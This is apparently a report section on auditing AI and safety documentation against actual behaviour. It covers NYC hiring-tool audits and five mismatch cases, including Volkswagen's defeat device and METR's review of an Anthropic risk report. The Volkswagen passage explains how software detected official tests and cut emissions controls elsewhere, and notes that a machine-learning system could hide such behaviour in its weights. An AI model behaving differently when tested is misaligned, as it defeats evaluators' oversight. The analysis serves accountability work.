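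The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't require employers to act on a disparity.

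The auditor in New York calculates a statistic that the city's rules define. The auditor doesn't use a design document or ask whether the tool works as its developer described, so the results can't show how well auditors detect false descriptions. But any audit scheme depends on companies accepting that the rule covers them, auditors getting adequate data and officials reading the reports carefully, and New York provides evidence on all three.

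Few audits appeared. Groves and colleagues counted 19 in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that students had checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications, though the law does not cover all of that software.

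Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the scores too little weight for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

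Employers seem to use the loophole. Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said that many employers consider themselves exempt because the tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" (reported by NYSSCPA, a society of accountants, 2024). A checkable entry on human oversight would at least give an inspector something to compare with the recruiters' logs.

The discretion also distorts the published results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. An employer that got a bad result could decide that the law did not apply after all, or stop using the tool, and might then never publish the audit.

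### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the high share of good ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such an audit can look complete, with the right table and an independent auditor's name, but have no connection with how the tool treats applicants.

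Even real records often came from other companies. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers usually couldn't tell how much, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Employers set different score thresholds, so a tool that treats groups equally at one company may not do so at another. Cen and Alur add that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

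Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the sex or race of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate must be between

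s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In the earlier example, suppose the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or 0.27 to 0.60. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either severe discrimination against women or a preference for them.

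Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had unknown backgrounds, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it puts all of these applicants in the same group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still too high to treat the published ratios as settled.

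The audits also suggest that regulators may not solve the problem of vague claims by prescribing a formula. An impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate. Very small groups caused some of the difficulty, because the law lets auditors leave out the ratios of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

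Some companies made strong claims based on these reports. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools passing grades on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no failing grades in that firm's published audits, possibly because clients that failed did not publish their results.

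Updated reports often replaced the old ones at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy could no longer compare them. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires an audit every year. Few reports gave a version number for the tool, so it was hard to tell whether a better ratio in the second year came from a better tool or from different applicants.

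### How the city checked them

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had identified one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

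This is close to a natural experiment in checking documents. Both teams reviewed the same audits under the same law, so the documents can't explain the difference in their findings. DCWP hadn't used its workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Some of the potential problems the Comptroller found may not be violations, but even if only half are, DCWP's review missed most of them.

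DCWP mainly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right agency. Even if every call had been routed correctly, DCWP would probably have received few complaints, because job applicants rarely know how a tool scored them.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate; previously, its staff had reviewed only paperwork. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law in mid-2025. The early audits therefore show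 how companies behave when they have little reason to expect a penalty.

### Declared and actual behaviour

None of these studies compared a developer's description with the running product, but researchers have done so on a large scale for mobile apps. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label, shown in the App Store, that declares what data an app collects.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues tested 1,687 apps from the German App Store. They put recognisable data on the phones, opened each app without tapping anything and recorded what it sent over the internet. At least 276 apps, about one in six, sent data that was missing from their privacy labels.

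The real proportion is presumably higher, because many apps collect more data once somebody logs in and uses them. Some of these developers may not have been lying, since apps often include advertising or analytics software from other companies, and a developer may not know everything that software sends. A design document can be wrong about third-party components for the same reason.

An error rate for privacy labels can't be applied directly to AI systems, because many app developers are individuals or tiny firms, and none had to face an independent auditor before publication. But a privacy label is a short form with fixed categories, and filling it in correctly requires no statistics. If one in six is wrong about something that simple, a regulator shouldn't assume that unchecked statements about error rates and training data are more reliable.

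*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, the closest study for AI in medicine, compared makers' websites with the FDA's clearance summaries for 119 devices with significant software. For 15 devices (12.6%), the website advertised AI or something like it, but the summary didn't mention AI and the FDA's list of AI devices didn't include the product. The study classed another 8 as contentious. Either the marketing exaggerated or the summary left out an important feature, and finding out which would require examining the devices.

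### Why developers write so little

In 2024, Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed 22 empirical studies of AI documentation and 37 proposed formats. They found that the people expected to write the documents often lacked time, resources and any reward for doing it well. The work also fitted badly with their existing tools and routines, and the information they needed was often scattered among teams that rarely communicated. A better template can help documentation fit those routines, as DocML tried to do, but it doesn't give engineers more time.

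Verma and colleagues, drawing on other research, similarly report that developers often work on several projects at once and see documentation as slow and optional, particularly for data. The problem gets worse when a company buys data from a supplier with poor records, because nobody at the company can then reconstruct how the data was labeled.

Some sections are also harder to write than others. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which users found the sections on limitations and uses the most difficult. To describe a limitation, a developer has to imagine people and settings outside the project, and may need to run new tests. For example, the developer of a sepsis model can list its training settings from memory, but has to find enough elderly patients to test it on before writing anything useful about how it performs for them.

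Liang and colleagues' study provides one of the few estimates of how long a model card takes to write. They added cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards were written by a Hugging Face employee, who took an average of 40 minutes and wrote about 600 words for each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card.

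Forty minutes is a short time, but it covers only writing down what is already known about a model. It doesn't include measuring anything, and it doesn't indicate how much work a document like the one the EU's AI Act requires would take. The example also shows how easily an outsider can write a presentable card. The writer had a background in AI but was documenting other people's work, and downloads still rose. If users respond mainly to whether a card exists, developers gain little from the slower work of making it accurate.

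Pressure from customers may lead companies to disclose more. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored around five times as many points as the rest on data, computing power and other inputs to their models. Business customers can demand such details before they sign a contract, which most chatbot users can't do. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information, so low scores partly reflect how little effort a company was willing to make.

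People who carry out audits under Local Law 144 told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose the most flattering data and still comply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list unreliable data and the narrow range of groups covered among the problems their auditing firm met. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience of such audits, argues that a purely mathematical test of bias is not enough to prevent discrimination.

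Auditors profit from broader audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But their complaint about data is consistent with what Gerchick and colleagues found in the published reports, and it would apply equally to an audit based on a design document. Local Law 144 specifies which ratios auditors must calculate but, as Cen and Alur note, not what access they should have to the tool. An auditor who has to ask the client for every file will tend to audit whatever the client is willing to share.

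## Cases in which the document and the system differed

After a disaster, investigators can demand files that a company might never show an auditor. A committee of the US House of Representatives received about 600,000 pages of records when it investigated the Boeing 737 MAX. Such records can show what a company had written, what its product did and who knew that the two differed. The fullest accounts of such differences concern aircraft and cars, which have official investigators and a long history of public inquiries. There are fewer such accounts for AI so far.

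### Boeing 737 MAX: the stale document

The 737 MAX was an update of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. Engineers first designed it for a rare high-speed turn, then extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. During development, the furthest MCAS could move the tail at one time rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could move the tail again.

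Boeing didn't record these changes in all the documents it gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review its certification of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing never updated some certification documents as MCAS evolved, and updated safety and hazard assessments inconsistently. Boeing also hadn't evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. The paperwork was so extensive and fragmented that the reviewers found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that the technical description lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how hard it could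 push the nose down.

The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the board that assessed training needs had no full account of it either. According to the House committee, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to approve this removal on the day his managers approved the stronger version. In 2022, a jury acquitted him of fraud charges over what he had told the agency.

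On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Most pilots first heard of MCAS after the first crash.

An engineer could have found the discrepancy simply by comparing the safety assessment, which gave a limit of 0.6 degrees, with the finished software, which had a limit of 2.5. But the FAA had delegated most of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review mentions signs that some of them worked under undue pressure. The rules for updated aircraft also let a manufacturer concentrate on the parts it had changed. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed those rules, but that the rules didn't adequately address the combined effect of changes or their effect on pilots.

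Correcting the number might not have been enough. Boeing had assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately act to reduce them. The crews on the accident flights didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Even an assessment that described the current aircraft correctly would have been wrong about the pilots if it kept the old assumption, so the aircraft also needed validation with ordinary crews dealing with several alarms at once.

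The committee also found a fault in the warning that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The warning was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX, but a software error made it work only if the airline had bought an optional display, which most hadn't. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to fix it in a later update, but didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. A traceability register would have a row for that warning, and testing it on an aircraft without the optional display would have exposed the fault.

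Democratic staff wrote the House report in much harsher language than the international reviewers used, but the two reports agree about the outdated documents. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence against the regulations. The chair of the international review made the point more mildly in his covering letter, writing that no set of rules will cover every situation in a complex system, so complying with all of them does not necessarily ensure safety.

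### Volkswagen: the function left out

A carmaker's application for an American emissions certificate has to list and justify every device, including software, that changes how the emission controls work in particular conditions. Volkswagen's applications for its diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards left out software that recognised the official laboratory test. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice to Volkswagen.

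The fraud came to light by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European regulators that diesels built for the stricter American market were clean, so it hired a team at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drive them on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in 2014. The Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW was generally within the limit.

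The road tests proved that something was wrong but didn't reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found excess emissions. According to the EPA's notice, the company admitted the truth only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Regulators had by then questioned the company for more than a year without getting the real explanation.

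Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later worked out the details in *How They Did It*. They had no source code, so they analysed the compiled software from the Bosch engine control computer, along with technical documents that had circulated among car enthusiasts. The software tracked how far the car had travelled since starting and compared this with stored curves for the distance covered at each moment of a standard test. If the car stayed between the curves, the software treated the drive as a test. It could store up to ten such profiles. The researchers then wrote a program that searched about 900 versions of the software, released over eight years, for the same pattern and found a possible defeat device in more than 400.

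The technical documents described this logic as an "acoustic" function, apparently concerned with engine noise. An auditor who compared the code with those documents would have found code that matched the description, and might well have looked no further. The most suspicious detail was that a noise setting depended on the exact timetable of a government test, which is easier to spot for someone who already suspects cheating. Comparing all the functions in the code with those listed in the certification filing should have raised questions, but doing this for every model of every car would have been a huge job.

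Measuring the exhaust on the road was much more reliable, because the software could avoid detection only in tests whose conditions had been programmed into it. The European Union has required on-road tests for new car models since 2017. In a machine-learning system, the equivalent of Volkswagen's curves could be spread across the learned weights. A search like Contag and colleagues' would not find it there, so unannounced tests in realistic conditions would matter even more.

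### Nimrod: the document written for its own sake

Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech drew on *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry he had led. The report describes in detail how a safety case can go through several organisations without anyone finding the hazard it was meant to find.

The danger on the Nimrod developed over decades. The original 1960s design ran a hot-air duct close to fuel tanks. A cooling system added around 1979 kept the duct hot for long periods in flight, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, fitted about ten years later, created a new way for fuel to escape. In 2006, fuel that probably overflowed during refuelling reached the duct and caught fire.

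BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case. Its engineers examined the compartment where the fire probably began. They cited the aircraft's service record and rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although the fleet had been averaging about 40 fuel leaks a year. Haddon-Cave also found that when BAE presented its results in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, although about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

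Two other organisations could have caught this. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft had commissioned the safety case, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser but supported the result without having read BAE's reports. The review calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blames a general belief that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe anyway.

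Anyone who looked up the number of leaks in the customer's own maintenance records would have found the error, without new tests or secret information. The adviser was independent, and its contract gave it a reason to look. But checking the evidence feels like a formality when everyone involved already believes the conclusion. A more detailed template would probably have produced a longer safety case with the same mistake.

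### Epic's sepsis model: the claim that did not hold elsewhere

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis predictor that hundreds of hospitals have used. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. In its material for customers, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

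Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
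| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model therefore missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. It also identified very few patients whom the doctors had overlooked, since 183 of the 2,552 sepsis patients got an alert but no timely antibiotics.

The two results could differ without either side having made an arithmetical mistake, because Michigan's patients differed from the ones Epic had used and the two teams defined sepsis differently. Timing had a particularly large effect. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the sepsis began. When they added scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, well within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests and drugs, and the model can use those orders in its predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction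 Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) later examined this problem with Michigan records from 2018 to 2020. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the performance behind the 0.87 came from patients whom the staff already suspected of having sepsis, so a hospital relying on that figure would overestimate the model's ability to give early warning.

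Epic objected that the 2021 study hadn't allowed for the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. There is some evidence that the model can help in the right setting. In a randomised trial of about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department (Tarabichi et al., 2022), patients whose care team saw the alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A tool with a mediocre AUC may therefore still be useful, but sales material that claims an impressive AUC for it is misleading.

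The medical news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with the problem Wong and colleagues found, but it also means hospitals run different versions, so no single figure from Epic can describe them all. From January 2025, federal rules required suppliers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about such tools, including any external validation. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping the requirement.

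Any hospital could have found the gap before showing nurses any alerts by doing the same analysis as Michigan. The analysis required stored records, a definition of sepsis and a few people who could analyse the data.

### Anthropic's risk report: the outside reader

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes regular risk reports on its most capable systems. The reports cover dangers across the company's models, so they resemble the frameworks in American state law more than a technical description of one product. But outsiders rely on them as they would on a technical description, and few can check them.

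Part of the August 2026 report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which the company's safety policy sets a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. According to the report, AI assistance was making research significantly faster, but Anthropic believed the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

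METR, the independent evaluator, saw internal data and a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

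In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. The public sentence wasn't clearly false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's doubt about the one question that mattered for its policy.

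METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. On Anthropic's combined benchmark score, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

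These numbers are too uncertain to prove that the threshold had been crossed by August, and they include models that came later. Access to the scores of unreleased models still made one alternative explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could have argued for a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it was checking Anthropic's account against Anthropic's records and would probably have missed an error in the records.

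Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to tell by how much. Brinsa reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a competitor would want a method for accelerating AI research. But it is also convenient for the company, and nobody outside can judge how many of the redactions it justifies.

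In October, METR had reviewed another part of the August report under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the text. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a document have little confidential information to disclose. Access to the underlying data lets them correct the document, but they may not be able to publish the supporting evidence.

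On 10 November, five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in documentation dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research. It is unclear how much METR influenced the decision. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold, but METR had been working inside the company since August.

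Months earlier, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had agreed with the conclusion about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's February report but found the evidence inadequate. One objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it, the issue in the August dispute. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report in response. Repeated outside review may therefore improve a document even when each round leaves something unresolved.

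### Comparing the five cases

| Case | In the document | In practice | Who noticed | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | An earlier, weaker MCAS in parts of the safety paperwork | Tail movement of up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly | Investigators and journalists, after a crash | Comparing the final software with the safety assessment; trials with ordinary pilots |
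| Volkswagen | No mention of software that recognised the test | High emissions on the road | University researchers | Testing on the road |
| Nimrod | Fuel leaks rated improbable | About 40 leaks a year across the fleet | Investigators, after a fatal fire | Looking at maintenance records |
| Epic sepsis model | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at one hospital | Researchers at that hospital | Testing on local patients before use |
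| Anthropic risk report | Research speed-up "not yet" a factor of two | Plausibly about two | An evaluator with internal access | Comparing the public text with the private version and the data |

Only two of these mismatches needed much technical skill to find. Volkswagen had hidden its software, and estimating Anthropic's rate of progress involved difficult statistics. In the other cases, somebody could have compared a statement with records or measurements that already existed or were easy to collect. The official checkers didn't do so, either because they weren't told about a change, as at the FAA, or because they didn't think they needed to look, as with the Nimrod. Epic's model had no such checker.

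Access to the code would have helped an auditor most with Boeing, somewhat with Volkswagen and hardly at all with Epic. The Nimrod's safety case and Anthropic's report depended on facts that aren't in any product's code. An auditor told to compare each document with its software would have had a fair chance of finding the difference in one or two of the five cases.

All five failures are easier to see afterward. The discrepancy between 0.6 and 2.5 degrees looks obvious once a journalist has put the figures side by side, but the engineers had thousands of pages and no reason to pick out that number. To prevent all five, a regulator would have to require road tests, simulator trials, local validation and access to internal data, and would pay for these checks on many products that had nothing wrong.

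### A fault caught before release

These cases can't show how often checks work, because investigators study failures. If an auditor finds a wrong threshold and the developer promptly corrects it, the error is usually recorded only in a confidential report. The BMW in the West Virginia study is a rare and little-remembered published example of a product that broadly matched its paperwork.

One well-documented success involved Swiss Post's online voting system. Swiss rules required Swiss Post to publish the source code and documentation of a new version before cantons could use it. Swiss Post had promised that this version would be "universally verifiable", meaning observers could detect any manipulation of the votes inside the system. To keep ballots secret, the system shuffled the encrypted votes, then produced a mathematical proof that the shuffle had not changed any of them.

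Swiss Post published the code in February 2019. Within weeks, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that the proof could be forged. The proof was reliable only if nobody knew how a certain set of numbers were mathematically related, but the code generated them in a way that let the operator know. A dishonest operator could therefore replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would also have needed control of its secured computers and help from insiders. That is true, but universal verifiability is meant to help in exactly that situation. No canton had used the new version in a vote.

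The conditions for finding the flaw were unusually favourable. The promise was precise enough for a mathematician to refute, and the researchers could read both the documents and the code, which the operator had to publish by law before release. Even so, the official certification process had missed the flaw. Swiss Post acknowledged that someone had already identified it in 2017 and that its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it.
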